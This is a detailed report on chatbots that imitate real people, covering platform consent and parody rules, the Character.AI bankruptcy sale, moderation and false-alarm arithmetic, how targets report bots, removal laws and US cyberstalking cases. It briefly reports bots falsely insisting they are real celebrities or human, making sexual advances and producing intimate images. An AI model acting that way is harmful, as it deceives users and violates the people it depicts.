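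The same company advertised sexual chat without filters. A visitor who expects sex and is given a woman's address by a chatbot is probably more dangerous to her than one who came to chat about video games, so such a site has more reason than Character.AI to check who its characters depict. Mozilla, the non-profit behind the Firefox browser, found that CrushOn.AI's terms make users solely responsible for what they submit.

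### Allowing public figures with a label

Some platforms let users imitate famous people as long as nobody is misled. This is reasonable because people have always made fun of the powerful, and requiring a politician's consent would allow only flattering bots of politicians. JanitorAI, unusually, bans bots of living politicians but allows bots of film stars. A platform concerned with protecting political satire would do nearly the opposite.

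In 2025, Reuters found dozens of flirtatious chatbots of Taylor Swift, Scarlett Johansson, Anne Hathaway, Selena Gomez and other celebrities on Meta's apps, all made without the stars' permission. Users had made many of them with Meta's chatbot-building tool, but a Meta employee had made at least three, including two "parody" bots of Swift. Over several weeks of tests, the bots often insisted they were the real stars, made sexual advances and suggested meeting. When testers asked for intimate pictures, some bots produced realistic images of the stars in lingerie or in the bath.

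A Meta spokesman, Andy Stone, told Reuters that the tools should not have produced those images and blamed poor enforcement of the company's policies. He said Meta banned "direct impersonation" but allowed celebrity characters it had labelled as parodies. Reuters found that some of the characters had no label. Meta deleted about a dozen of the bots, including some labelled ones, shortly before the article appeared.

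The missing label was only a small part of what went wrong. Even if every one of those bots had been labelled "parody", they would still have made sexual advances in the name of women who had not agreed to it. Visitors would have known they weren't talking to the celebrity, but she would still have had no say in what the bot did.

The label may not even correct the belief for long, since it is on the character's page and the visitor is reading the chat. In November 2026, Phillips asked chatbots on several companion apps whether they were human. On one app, Nastia, a character said it was not quite human, while another claimed to be "fully flesh and blood". Since January 2026, California has required operators of companion chatbots to tell users that they are talking to AI, according to Terms.Law. A visitor to a labelled bot in California might read both the label and this notice, then have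 a long conversation with a character that contradicts them.

A disclaimer could make matters worse for a private person. Most parody depends on an audience that knows the original, so a "parody" of a 15-year-old girl is funny only to people at her school, whom she has to see regularly. If the bot reveals her real address, a disclaimer doesn't make the address less accurate. For both reasons, JanitorAI seems right not to accept disclaimers for bots of private individuals.

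### Relying on the maker's promise

Many services accept the user's word that the person imitated has agreed. Pika, a video software company, banned characters of real people who had not given explicit consent in the 2024 version of its *Acceptable use Policy*, and made users "solely responsible" for having that consent. Cantina requires people who make bots to have the person's express consent, and its rule probably has a similar effect. Character.AI's guidelines also require permission, but if nobody checks it, the company is relying on the user's word too.

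A promise of this kind may stop people who had not thought about consent, such as a fan who assumes that anyone on YouTube can be made into a bot. It also gives the company a simple reason to delete the bot and makes it harder for the maker to claim later that he didn't know the rule. The company benefits most, because the promise shifts blame to the maker and requires almost nothing of the company.

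Terms of service that require makers to promise they have consent deter those who would have stopped if asked, but not someone who builds a bot to frighten his ex. Florence ran accounts in other women's names and harassed them for years, so a consent box would probably not have stopped him.

### Asking the target

Synthesia, whose software makes videos presented by lifelike avatars, can build a custom avatar from footage of a real person, but only with that person's explicit consent. This rule also applies to celebrities and politicians.

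Requiring a recording from the person being imitated is a much stronger safeguard than a promise from the maker. Florence could edit the professor's photographs, but he could not have persuaded her to record herself for him. The delay might also help a little, since a maker acting in anger would have to wait.

The check works because an avatar can't be made without footage of the person, so the company can ask for consent when it receives the footage. A persona bot needs only a few lines of text. To ask the target for her consent, a character platform would have to know that a character called Emma, 29, from Bristol, was based on a real woman, and then identify her. Only the maker could tell the company, and a hostile maker won't. A platform could require consent whenever someone uploads a realistic photograph or a voice sample, which would stop the most convincing copies but not bots made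 only from text.

Verified consent also has problems in relationships. A woman might happily let her boyfriend make a bot of her and feel differently after they split up, so she needs to be able to withdraw her consent, as the influencers in the Taiwanese project could. An abusive partner might also force her to agree, leaving the platform with a recording of her consent that seems valid. Some of the abusers that Freed and colleagues studied similarly forced their victims to reveal passwords.

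Even freely given consent doesn't settle what a bot may do. Caryn Marjorie agreed to CarynAI but was horrified by the chats. A consent form for a persona bot would need to cover sexual conversation, personal details and who can talk to the bot. Requiring one would rule out bots of people who died without signing it. The families of Crecente and Setzer would probably welcome that, but some bereaved people who find comfort in such bots would not.

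### Who will set Character.AI's rules?

A new owner may soon set Character.AI's rules. When the company filed for bankruptcy on 12 October, it warned in *An Update on Character.ai* that it would wind the platform down if it found no suitable buyer. Closure would have had one advantage for targets of harassment, since every persona bot on the site would presumably have stopped replying on the same day.

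Two days after the filing, a coalition of state attorneys general, the states' chief legal officers, told the court that any sale had to deal with unresolved safety and privacy problems (Bot Mutiny, *Character.AI Bankruptcy*, 2026). The court approved the procedures for an auction on 4 November, according to the company's *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026). The standard contract offered to bidders left out all nine conditions that 39 states and the District of Columbia had requested (Rijo, *Character.ai sale contract omits 40 attorneys general's user data conditions*, 2026).

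The eventual winner, Smirks and Pangs Acquisition, was formed on 13 November. A day later, the bankrupt chatbot startup chose it as the opening bidder, at $10 million, and tried to keep its backer secret. The judge made disclosure a condition of approving the bid, and the backer turned out to be Octave Advisors, a New York investment firm, according to Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data*. By then, 42 attorneys general had moved to block the sale, saying the data included the chat histories of more than 21 million American accounts, 2.1 million of them belonging to minors.

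The auction raised the price to more than $32 million, including $24.7 million in cash, according to The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026). Disney won a licence to some of the company's technology and certain other assets with a separate $20 million bid, but will not run the platform.

According to *Character.AI Sold for $32 Million in Bankruptcy Auction* (Faisal, 2026), the court has not yet approved either deal. If it approves them, the company expects to complete the sales at the end of December. If the Smirks and Pangs deal falls through, a backup bidder, Immersive Holdings, can buy the platform.

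The buyer has said very little about safety. In *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction*, it committed to maintaining Character.AI's "high safety and privacy standards" but made no specific promise about bots of real people. Users made at least four bots of Setzer under those standards, so keeping the same standards would not be much of an improvement for targets.

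It is also unclear how long the buyer would have to keep its promises. Rijo (2026) explained in *Character.ai's $10m sale hinges on moving chats without further consent* that the privacy promises in the buyer's contract of 16 November end when the sale closes, unless the judge adds duties to the sale order. That contract was for the $10 million bid, and the final terms may differ. According to Terms.Law, Character.AI already reserves the right to change its terms at its own discretion, so a new owner who inherits them could loosen or tighten the impersonation rule without asking anyone.

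Makers own their characters, but the terms give the company a permanent, transferable licence to use them for any purpose, even after the makers close their accounts. The privacy policy also lets the company keep popular public characters running after their makers leave, which probably explains some of the orphaned bots that Kieserman and colleagues found.

The attorneys general are mainly trying to protect people who used Character.AI, especially children. A target who has never had an account is not among them, yet a bot's definition may contain her address and her employer's name, and the buyer would get that text along with the bot. A new owner that wanted to reassure targets could start by searching the definitions it bought for street addresses and phone numbers.

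### The move to smaller developers

Tightening the rules on large platforms sends some users elsewhere. 404 Media's *'Lobotomized': Character.AI Is Showing What AI Enshittification Looks Like* described users' complaints about advertisements, usage limits and stricter guardrails. When Character.AI barred under-18s from open-ended chat, teenagers asked on Reddit for alternatives, and small developers went there to recruit them. "You'd be stupid not to, right?" one of them, Dennis Colley, told The Bureau of Investigative Journalism (*Meet the developers cashing in on AI intimacy*, 2026).

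These services can be very small. Noé Campo built Seewa AI in three weeks in Paris and had nearly 400 users when the reporters spoke to him. Rudolf Fancsiki runs a role-play app from Romania, where he and his wife read the flagged content themselves. A target who found a bot of herself on such a site would depend on one or two people to understand her complaint and act on it. They might respond faster than a large company, or they might be unavailable or have lost interest in the project.

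Some small sites grow quickly. Minh Luong started OpenCharacter alone in London, gained his first 10,000 users largely by commenting on Reddit, and later sold the site. He said it now has 100,000 users. He had let users connect their own AI models, including some that other people had stripped of their safety training and that would "pretty much say anything". For persona bots, a site's written rules are only one layer of protection. The model can also refuse, as Muse's did twice when asked to play a Vanniall who never said no, but a site can't count on such refusals when users bring their own models.

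On the small sites, Campo and Luong could both read their users' conversations, although Seewa AI told its users that chats were encrypted and private. This is bad for users, but it could help a target, because the developer could check what a bot had told strangers about them. Seewa AI also charges users to create a custom character, so someone who made a bot there would probably leave a payment record, whereas someone can make one on Character.AI without leaving such a record.

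Banning such sites one by one probably wouldn't work because the demand would remain, the researcher Cristina López G told the reporters. Some users already teach each other to build chatbots without safeguards. A bot that runs on its maker's own computer isn't subject to any platform's rules, but it also has no audience, so the maker would have to find strangers to talk to it.

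## How do platforms find these bots, and how can a target get one removed?

A ban on bots of private people has no effect until somebody notices the bot. Platforms use automatic filters to look for banned bots and also rely on complaints. The filters mostly recognise bad language and famous names, so the target of a bot made out of spite usually has to find and report it herself.

### How platforms look for persona bots

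The simplest tool is a word filter, which rejects a character if its text contains a forbidden word. Kieserman and colleagues, who collected 5.8 million Character.AI bots, confirmed that the site uses a basic one to block slurs and profanity. They also reported a character described as a "pedophile" to the company, but the character was still online several months later.

Character.AI may run checks that outside researchers can't see. In 2025 a spokesperson told Harrison Dupré that its staff look for bad characters as well as answering reports, and that they use industry-standard and custom blocklists. But the company missed a character whose description contained the word, and then did not act on a report about the character.

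Even a word filter that works perfectly does little to protect a private person. Florence's bots were dangerous because they contained personal details, which a profanity filter does not detect.

Platforms also keep lists of blocked names. Character.AI said it was constantly adding to its blocklist to stop users from creating characters like the bots of Sewell Setzer. This can prevent bots of a pop star, or of a dead teenager whose name has been in the news. But platforms don't add a schoolteacher's name until she complains, and they may hesitate even then, because dozens of other women and a few fictional characters probably share it.

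Face matching compares the picture a bot's maker uploads with reference pictures of known people. A company can easily collect pictures of film stars, but a private person would have to send in her own, which is a lot to ask of someone who wants less information about herself online. Researchers found that 14 of 30 companion apps let users upload an image of a real person to represent the companion or shape its appearance, according to Indicator's *AI companion apps are a nonconsensual nightmare*. Face matching could help on those apps, but it cannot find a bot made only of text.

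A more promising way to protect private people would be to filter for personal details. CHAI's *Urgent Help and Support Services* describes a system that scans every user message in real time as part of a self-harm protocol. A platform with such a system could also scan its characters' replies for street addresses and phone numbers. The scan would catch addresses the model made up, too.

Grace Brigham, one of the researchers who examined the 30 apps, told Indicator that the apps seem to rely mainly on reports from the people affected. Some have a commercial reason not to look harder, because they advertise bots of people the user knows. Brigham's team found almost 150 ads on Meta's services for making avatars that resemble "someone you know" or "someone you shouldn't". One app, Linky AI, advertised digital girlfriends who look like "a friend, colleague, or ex".

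Staff on a large site can't realistically check every new character. Character.AI told Harrison Dupré that users create hundreds of thousands of characters a day. Checking 200,000 a day for one minute each would take more than 400 full-time moderators, and a minute is rarely enough to find out that a character called Emma is based on someone's real chemistry teacher.

### Why a good filter still produces mostly false alarms

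Harassing bots are probably rare among all the characters on a site, which makes them hard to find even with an accurate filter. As an invented example, suppose 1,000 of a platform's 10 million bots are harassing somebody, and the platform's filter catches 90% of harassing bots and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones. It would flag 900 harassing bots and about 100,000 harmless ones. Suppose another platform runs the same filter only on the 10,000 bots that people have reported, of which 2,000 are harassing. It would flag 1,800 harassing bots and 80 harmless ones.

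| | Every bot on a site | Reported bots only |
|---|---|---|
| Bots checked | 10,000,000 | 10,000 |
| Harassing bots among them | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| Harassing bots flagged (90%) | 900 | 1,800 |
| Harmless bots flagged (1%) | 99,990 | 80 |
| All flags | 100,890 | 1,880 |
| Share of flags that are right | 0.9% | 96% |

The filter is equally accurate on both platforms. It fails on the first because the harmless bots it wrongly flags, 1% of about ten million, far outnumber the 1,000 harassing ones. A moderator who spent five minutes on each flag would need about 8,400 hours, more than four years of full-time work, to find the 900 harassing bots the filter catches. Reviewing the second platform's flags would take about a month.

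Improving the filter would not easily solve this. For even half of the first platform's flags to be right, the filter could wrongly flag only about one in every 11,000 harmless bots. Software that cannot distinguish a real Emma from a fictional one is unlikely to be that accurate.

The second column somewhat overstates how well a filter would do, because the harmless bots that people report tend to look suspicious. A filter would probably make more mistakes with these, which might include a cruel parody of a politician or a fictional bully with a realistic name. If it wrongly flagged 10% of the harmless reported bots, 1,800 of its 2,600 flags (69%) would still be right.

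Reports are so useful because the person complaining knows that this Emma exists and has not agreed to the bot, information the software lacks. A platform would therefore probably protect more targets by making it easy to complain and reading complaints quickly than by buying a better filter. Friends and colleagues should be able to report too, since they may find the bot first.

Platforms still need filters, especially ones that look for home addresses, because people can't report a bot they haven't found. When a bot is flagged, the platform could ask the maker whether the character is a real person instead of deleting it. An innocent maker could answer in a few seconds. The question would not stop a stalker, but it might make a pupil think again about a bot of his teacher.

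In *We Investigated Character.AI and Found a Horror Show. Now It's Bankrupt*, Harrison Dupré (2026) called Character.AI's moderation "extraordinarily flawed" and its approach to safety deeply reactive. The arithmetic partly justifies waiting for reports, but not leaving a reported bot online for months.

### Finding the bot and saving evidence

A target might learn about a bot from a friend, from an alert for her name, like the one Drew Crecente received, or from strangers who write to her as if they had already met. If a stranger mentions a chat, she can ask which site it was on and whether he still has the link, because the site's search may not show the bot.

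A target should save the evidence before she reports the bot, because the page may disappear as soon as the company acts. When a reporter from the Daily Dot (2024) tried to message the bot of Jennifer Crecente, it was already gone. The useful details to save are the link, the bot's name and picture, the greeting, the maker's username and any count of chats, along with the date she saved them.

The bot's replies are harder to preserve because they differ from one visitor to the next. A friend can chat with the bot if reading the replies would upset the target. Screenshots should cover the chat from the start, so that a moderator or police officer can see that nobody coaxed the bot into its answers. The target should keep any messages strangers have sent her, because a detail that appears in both those messages and the bot's replies helps connect the two.

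Deleting a bot could also destroy records that would identify its maker. Investigators in the Florence case relied partly on subscriber records, so a target who may want to go to the police should ask the company to keep its records when it takes the bot down.

The maker may react badly when the bot disappears. CHAI promises that makers will not learn who reported their characters, but a man who has shown his bot to only three people can guess who reported it. A woman who is afraid of a former partner may want to talk to the police or a domestic abuse service before she reports the bot, so that she has some protection in place when it is removed.

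### Reporting without an account

Most reporting tools are built for users, but the target may never have used the service. A dash in the table means no information is available.

| Service | How to report | Account needed? | Deadline for an answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Character.AI | Support form | — | None on its Safety Center's overview page |
| JanitorAI | Button on the bot's page, email or ticket form | Not for email | None |
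| CHAI | Inside the app, for a character or a single message | Apparently yes | — |
| OpenAI, for custom GPTs | "Report GPT" in the menu under the bot's name | — | — |
| Google, for its own AI tools | Complaint form with a selfie check | Yes | — |

JanitorAI's *How To Report Content* is the most helpful of these to an outsider. It lists three ways to report content, and moderators review every report. But their decisions are final under JanitorAI's *Content Guidelines Glossary*, so a target should include everything she has in her first message. Character.AI's Safety Center lists reporting as one of its four topics. According to ConductAtlas' *User Reporting Mechanism*, its overview page gives no response times or steps for taking a complaint further.

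To report a bot on CHAI, the target would apparently have to install the app that somebody is using to harass her. OpenAI lets people report custom GPTs (versions of ChatGPT that users set up for a particular purpose) from the GPT's own page.

Google asks people who complain about AI copies of themselves to sign in and take a selfie. Its moderators therefore don't have to guess whether the complainant is the person in the picture, a problem character platforms have not solved. But the target has to give another company an image of her face. The form also does not accept audio files, and it covers only content made with Google's own tools, so it does not help with a bot on another company's site.

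Where no such check exists, the target has to prove the match herself. A page on her employer's website with the same photograph and job title would probably be enough. Pointing out any address, phone number or workplace in the bot's text would also help, since a moderator can check those most easily.

Some users of companion apps have found the staff hostile. In interviews for *Intimacy as Service, Harm as Externality* (2026), one participant said a Replika moderator had sent a "wall of legalese" and suggested that the user had probably tried to get around the app's safeguards. Another had left the app Nomi because its developers became confrontational with people who raised genuine problems. A third could not post a complaint because of technical faults. These accounts come from a few people complaining about their own companions. Unlike them, a target never talked to the bot, so nobody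 can plausibly tell her that she provoked it.

### How long it takes

Character platforms do not seem to publish figures on how quickly they answer people who find bots of themselves. The known response times come from a few cases, nearly all on Character.AI.

| Bot | Who complained | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Jennifer Crecente | Her father, by support form | Automated reply with a case number |
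| Jennifer Crecente | Her uncle, on X | Company announced removal within an hour and a half |
| Sewell Setzer | A journalist, with links | Deleted soon afterwards |
| Victims of school shootings | Journalists | Only some deleted |
| A "pedophile" character | University researchers | Still online several months later |

The company acted fastest when the complaint was public or about to become public. These cases are only weak evidence that publicity works and the form does not. The father's form might have worked within a few days if his brother had not posted, and people whose reports went smoothly have no reason to call a newspaper. As far as the researchers reported, the character that stayed up was not a copy of a real person, so moderators may have judged it under different rules.

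Publicity is a poor option for most targets. Few have tens of thousands of followers, and a public complaint about a bot leads curious people to look at it. It also shows the maker that he has succeeded, which matters if he is a resentful stalker who wants to see the target frightened.

If Character.AI changes owners while a target's complaint is pending, the target should probably send it again, because the new staff may not recognize the old case number.

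### Copies

A target may also have to stop a deleted bot from coming back. In a letter to Character.AI, Drew Crecente demanded that the company block any further attempts to re-create his daughter. The Daily Dot wrote that it was unclear how the company could keep users from making characters of people without their consent.

A platform can do part of this fairly easily. It has the text and picture of the bot it just deleted, so it can search for other characters that reuse them and check new ones as users create them. It can also look at what else the same maker has built. A target should ask for these checks explicitly, because a moderator working through a queue may deal only with the reported link.

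A target has to complain separately to each other site that hosts a copy of the bot. For intimate images, services such as StopNCII let companies share hashes, which are digital fingerprints that identify a picture without revealing it, so that other platforms can block the same file. There seems to be no similar shared list for character definitions, and one would work less well because a maker can describe the same woman in different words. A target therefore has to search each site herself, including small ones run by a single developer.

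### What blocking cannot do

Blocking is the most common defence against cyberstalking. For *Block?* (2024), Fissel and Lee surveyed 880 Americans aged 18 to 25 who had been cyberstalked in the previous year, and 64% had blocked calls, messages or other contact. Blocking was the only step 29% had taken, and about a quarter had done nothing.

None of this would affect a persona bot, because the bot never contacts the target and she has no incoming message to block. On JanitorAI, the "Report" button is next to a "Block" button, and a frightened person could easily press the wrong one. Blocking a character presumably hides it only from the person who blocks it, so strangers could keep talking to the bot.

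Some other defences in the survey would help more. About one in five respondents had changed their daily activities, which could help a target whose bot gives out her gym or working hours. If she changed her phone number, the bot would give out the old one until its maker updated it. But deleting her own accounts, which 22% had done, might cut her off from friends who could warn her about the bot.

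The survey dates from the winter of 2017–18, before character platforms existed, and defined cyberstalking so broadly that two unwanted messages could count. Many of these people had probably dealt with a nuisance that blocking could end. Respondents who had felt fear had twice the odds of taking some protective step, but a target who doesn't know about the bot won't feel that fear.

While she waits for the platform to act, the most useful thing a target can do is probably to tell the people around her about the bot. A receptionist, neighbour or relative who knows that strangers may arrive with a false story can turn them away and write down their names. The conversation is embarrassing, particularly if the bot is sexual, but otherwise these people may hear the false story first.

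### Laws that can force a removal

A target can also ask for removal under the law. The laws that help depend on where she lives, and most were not written with chatbots in mind.

| Law | What it covers | Deadline | How it treats a persona bot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take It Down Act, US | Nude or sexual images of an identifiable person, real or AI-made | 48 hours | May cover its pictures, never its text |
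| Digital Services Act, EU | Anything illegal under EU or national law | None fixed | Covers what the maker wrote; unsettled for the model's replies |
| Data-protection law, EU and UK | Personal data about a living person | One month, or up to three in complex cases | Covers text and pictures, even in a private bot |
| Online Safety Act, UK | Content that amounts to a criminal offence | None fixed | Covers bots that other users can talk to |

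#### The Take It Down Act

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer-protection agency, began enforcing the removal part of this law on 19 May 2026. Within 48 hours of a valid request, a platform must take down an intimate image shared without the consent of the person shown, along with any identical copies it knows of. A valid request needs a signature, enough information to find the image, a brief statement that the person did not consent, and contact details. The FTC advises companies to accept requests from people without accounts and to give each request a tracking number. It can seek penalties of $53,088 per violation.

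Character platforms probably have to comply with the Act. The National Law Review explains that it applies to services that mainly provide a forum for user-generated content such as messages, images and games, and a site full of user-made characters seems to fit. The FTC (2026) sent reminders to 15 large companies, including Meta, Discord and X, but to no dedicated character platform. However, it does not limit itself to social networks, and its template for warning letters to "nudify" sites, which use AI to undress people in photographs, cites the lack of a removal process as a potential violation.

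The Act covers only nude or sexually explicit images. If a maker used a faked nude photograph of the target as a bot's profile picture, she could have the picture removed within two days, but the bot could keep inviting strangers to her house. Lingerie pictures, like some that Meta's celebrity bots produced, would probably not qualify. It is also unclear whether an image that a bot generates inside one visitor's chat counts as published.

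A target can sometimes use copyright law to get an ordinary photograph removed. If she took the picture herself, she owns the rights, and a US platform that ignores a proper copyright notice risks liability for the copy. This also leaves the bot's text in place, and the bot's maker may learn her name from the notice.

#### The Digital Services Act

Under the EU's Digital Services Act, every company that stores content for its users must let anyone report illegal content electronically, whether or not they have an account. The company must confirm receipt, make a timely decision and tell the person what it decided. If it deletes a bot, it must give the maker its reasons, but it may reveal who complained only if strictly necessary.

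Even very small companies must accept such reports, so Seewa AI, which one man built in Paris, would need a way for targets to complain. Small firms do not have to offer an internal appeal if they reject a complaint, so a target might have to go to a regulator or a court.

The Act does not make persona bots illegal. The target has to identify another law that the bot breaks, such as a national law on privacy, insult or harassment, and these laws differ between countries. A character's name, picture and definition are clearly user-supplied content. The replies come from the company's own model, and it is not settled whether the same rules apply to them. This may not matter much in practice, because removing the user's content removes the bot.

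#### The right to erasure

Data-protection law may be the best fit for a private person in Europe, because she doesn't have to show that the bot is sexual, threatening or criminal. Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), she can ask a company to erase data about her, whether or not she is a customer, if, for instance, the company had no lawful basis for using it. Britain kept its own version of the law after leaving the EU.

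A December 2025 ruling by the EU's Court of Justice strengthens a target's position. Somebody had posted an advertisement on a Romanian classifieds site that falsely offered a woman's sexual services, with her photographs and phone number. The site deleted it within an hour of her complaint, but other sites had already copied it. The court held that the company running the site was itself responsible for the personal data in the advertisement. It also held that the company should have checked, before publishing an advertisement containing sensitive data, that the advertiser was the person shown or had her explicit consent. Nobody has yet established how far the ruling applies to character platforms, but a sexual bot of a named woman is an obvious parallel.

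The right to erasure has exceptions for freedom of expression, which would protect much political parody. It also covers only living people, so Esther Ghey could ask for a bot of herself to be erased, but not one of her late daughter.

The same law lets a person ask a company what data it holds about her, which is one of the few ways to ask about a bot she cannot see. The company would have to search its character definitions for information about her, and it may say it cannot do this reliably. It could also withhold details that would identify the maker. A target who strongly suspects that an ex has built a private bot still risks little by asking.

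Finding out where to send a removal request can be difficult. *Playing Games with My Heart* (2026), an evaluation of five companion apps, found that Linky and Nomi did not give the information about people's data rights that the GDPR requires, and that both reserved the right to use data for "any purpose". The AI Accountability Lab, a research group in Ireland, likewise found that companion apps' policies leave out which rights apply and how to exercise them. People have these rights even if the policy omits them. But someone copied on Linky, which advertised companions resembling an ex, would have particular trouble learning how to object.

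#### The Online Safety Act

The UK's Online Safety Act requires services where users can encounter each other's content to take illegal content down swiftly once they know about it. They must also accept complaints from "affected persons", a category that covers most targets because it includes people in the UK who are the subject of content on a service they do not use. Services must give priority to certain offences, including stalking and harassment. Fines under the Act can reach £18 million or 10% of worldwide revenue, whichever is higher.

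In November 2024, after the discovery of chatbots imitating Molly Russell and Brianna Ghey, the British regulator Ofcom explained how the Online Safety Act applies to chatbots. A service falls under the Act if users can create chatbots and share them with other users, and whatever those chatbots write counts as user-generated content. The British rules are therefore clearer than the EU's about the model's replies.

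A platform still has to judge whether the content amounts to an offence, which may depend on the intentions of a maker it knows nothing about. When a bot produced the content, the platform must consider the state of mind of whoever it can assume controls the bot. With a persona bot, that is presumably the maker, who may not have planned a particular reply. A single unkind bot of a teacher might not be criminal, in which case the Act would not require its removal. Ofcom does not settle individual complaints. It can use them as evidence that a company's whole system is failing, but any resulting action may come too late for the person who complained.

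The Act mostly leaves out chatbots that only one person can talk to, unless they search the web or produce pornography. A private role-play like the one Vanniall tested could fall outside the Act. In February 2026 the British government announced that it would extend the illegal-content duties to all chatbot providers.

Many other new chatbot rules protect users, through age checks or reminders that the character is not human. The Live Science opinion article *AI chatbots are turbocharging violence against women and girls* argues that a ban on children's use would not have prevented harms to society at large. It calls for companies to test chatbots and assess their risks before release and regularly afterwards. For persona bots, testers could check whether they can build a character that includes a private person's address, and how long the company takes to remove the character after someone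 without an account complains.

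## Which crimes does the maker of such a bot commit?

Building a text chatbot of a real person does not seem to be a crime in itself in the United States, Britain or the European Union. The maker commits a crime by using the bot to frighten, endanger or defraud somebody, and the charge that fits best is usually a stalking offence older than character platforms. One of James Florence's seven cyberstalking counts covered his bots of the professor. His conviction on that count appears to be the only one of its kind, and because he pleaded guilty, no court had to rule on how the law applies to a persona bot.

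### The US cyberstalking law

Federal prosecutors would use section 2261A of the US criminal code, which govinfo's *Title 18—Crimes and Criminal Procedure* sets out in full. They have to prove that the defendant used the mail, an online service or a similar channel for a "course of conduct", and that he meant to kill, injure, harass or intimidate someone, or to watch them for one of those purposes. The conduct must also have put that person in reasonable fear of death or serious injury, or have caused, or been likely to cause, substantial emotional distress. The maximum sentence is usually five years.

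A maker uses an online service whenever he creates or edits a character, so he easily meets that requirement of the law. Before 2013, the law covered online stalking only if the victim was in another state. The current text has no such condition, so a maker can commit the crime against someone in his own state.

Intent is harder to prove. A pupil who expects his teacher to laugh at a bot doesn't mean to harass her, even if she is upset. A maker also doesn't become a stalker just because the model produces a cruel line that he didn't write. But if he learns that the bot is giving out the real person's address and leaves the bot online, a jury could infer that he wanted strangers to have the address.

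Since 2013 the law has covered not only conduct that causes distress but also conduct that "attempts to cause" it or that a reasonable person would expect to cause it. A prosecutor could therefore charge the maker of a bot even if the target first heard of it from the police.

Courts disagree about whether the law protects unusually sensitive victims. The Third Circuit, the federal appeals court for Pennsylvania, New Jersey and Delaware, thought it could apply to distress that nobody would have predicted. The Fifth Circuit, which covers Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, took the opposite view in *United States v. Jubert* (2025). The disagreement might matter for a mildly mocking bot, but hardly for a sexual one that includes a real address.

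The law also covers distress to the person's close family or partner. Somebody who built a bot of a dead girl to torment her father could be guilty of stalking him. Nothing suggests that the maker of the Crecente bot intended that.

If the victim is under 18, the maximum sentence rises by five years. That increase normally doesn't apply if the offender was also under 18, or if the victim was at least 15 and no more than three years younger than the offender. Most bots that pupils make of each other would fall within this exception.

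### Is one bot one act or many?

A course of conduct means at least two acts with a continuing purpose. The Third and Fifth Circuits read this to require that the defendant used the mail or an online service at least twice. Florence built at least three bots and posted hundreds of times, so the number of uses wasn't at issue. It would be for a man who builds one bot in ten minutes and never goes back to it.

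The bot's maker could argue that he committed only one act, like a person who puts up a poster that many people read, and that the bot's replies come from the company's model. In *Jubert*, the Fifth Circuit said the requirement excludes isolated statements and accidental communication.

A prosecutor could answer that the maker set the bot up to send a new message to each visitor. A man who programs a machine to phone a woman every hour makes many calls, even if he programs it only once. The comparison is imperfect because the calls reach the woman, while the bot replies to strangers who chose to talk to it. The maker probably has the better argument, since American courts generally resolve real doubt about the meaning of a criminal law in the defendant's favour.

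Few makers stop at one act. Sharing the link, adding the victim's new address or sending her a screenshot would each be another act. According to Justia's summary of *United States v. Ackell* (2018), the trial judge refused to tell jurors that they must agree on which acts made up the course of conduct, and the First Circuit, the appeals court for most of New England, upheld the refusal. Some jurors could therefore rely on the bot and a threatening email, while others relied on the bot and a fake profile.

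### What courts made of earlier impersonators

Shawn Sayer did much of what Florence's bots did, but without chatbots. According to the First Circuit's *United States v. Sayer* (2014), his girlfriend in Maine left him in 2006. He kept turning up at shops and other places she went, and he kept approaching her after she obtained a protection order. In 2008 he posted a Craigslist advertisement with pictures of her in lingerie, directions to her house and a list of sexual acts she would supposedly perform. Men came to her door for eight months. She changed her name and moved to Louisiana, where a stranger arrived and greeted her by the new name. After she returned to Maine, as many as six men came in one night.

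Sayer argued that the First Amendment to the US Constitution protected his posts as speech. The court disagreed, because the posts had served only to carry out a crime. It also upheld the maximum sentence of five years, well above the 37 to 46 months that sentencing guidelines recommended. The trial judge had said that the guidelines did not account for the danger of using anonymous strangers, since the victim could not know how far they might go. He also said that Sayer's posts about her would stay online permanently.

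A judge could say the same of a persona bot that gives strangers a woman's address. Sayer tricked his visitors, whereas many of a bot's visitors know they are talking to software. But cyberstalking doesn't require deception, so a maker who wanted men to go to her house could be guilty even if none of them believed she had written the invitation.

Mark Uhlenbrock's case is even closer to a chatbot, because he wrote at length in his victim's voice. In 2020 he posted nude pictures of a former girlfriend, a flight attendant, on Reddit with first-person sexual stories. The stories gave her maiden name, employer and home state, and encouraged men to approach her on flights. He told the court that he had not directed the posts at her, and that she had found out only because a family friend sent her a link.

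The Fifth Circuit rejected this defence in *United States v. Uhlenbrock* (2024). Uhlenbrock had already pleaded guilty to stalking the victim once, and she had found his earlier posts each time, so the jury could conclude that he expected her to find these too. It could also infer that he meant to harass her by sending strange men to look for her. A bot maker with no such history would have a better chance with this defence, especially if his bot was unlisted or private.

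The court held that the First Amendment did not protect Uhlenbrock's stories because they were defamatory. He had falsely presented them as the victim's own words and called her an addicted exhibitionist. That reasoning would be weaker for a persona bot, since a visitor who knows a machine is talking may not take its stories as her own account.

### How free speech limits the crime

After Georgetown's law school rejected Ho Ka Terence Yung, he blamed the former student who had interviewed him. Justia's *United States v. Yung* (2022) describes what followed. Yung published fake obituaries of the interviewer's wife and son, and blogs in the interviewer's name that boasted of child rape. He also posed as the wife and advertised for a sex slave. The family received hundreds of calls from men wanting sex, and strangers came to the house.

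The Third Circuit upheld his conviction, but its judges worried about how much else the law might catch. The government had argued that the law was about conduct, and the judges replied that it "reaches a lot of speech". For example, it might catch somebody who fills a councillor's voicemail with complaints or keeps posting angry comments about a senator, since they might mean to annoy and might well cause distress.

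The court read the law's intent element narrowly to avoid striking the law down. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Court Limits Ban on Speech That Causes "Substantial Emotional Distress"* reprints much of the ruling. To intimidate, a person must put the victim in fear of death or injury. To harass, he must distress the victim "by threatening, intimidating, or the like". The Fifth Circuit adopted this reading in *Jubert*. Five months earlier, in *Uhlenbrock*, it had used a dictionary definition of "harass" that included pestering.

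Under the narrow reading, a maker whose bot invites men to a woman's home would still be guilty, as Yung was. A maker whose bot calls a named teacher stupid, boring and badly dressed would probably not be committing a federal crime in the states those courts cover, even if they hoped to make her miserable.

Eugene Volokh, the law professor who runs the blog, called the ruling an improvement but noted that its reference to speech "integral" to a crime always complicates matters. Courts can allow such speech to be punished. When the crime consists almost entirely of speech, as with a chatbot, a court can reason in a circle, treating the words as unprotected because they are part of stalking and the conduct as stalking because of the words. The clearest way to avoid this is to look for some further harm, such as sending strangers to the victim's house.

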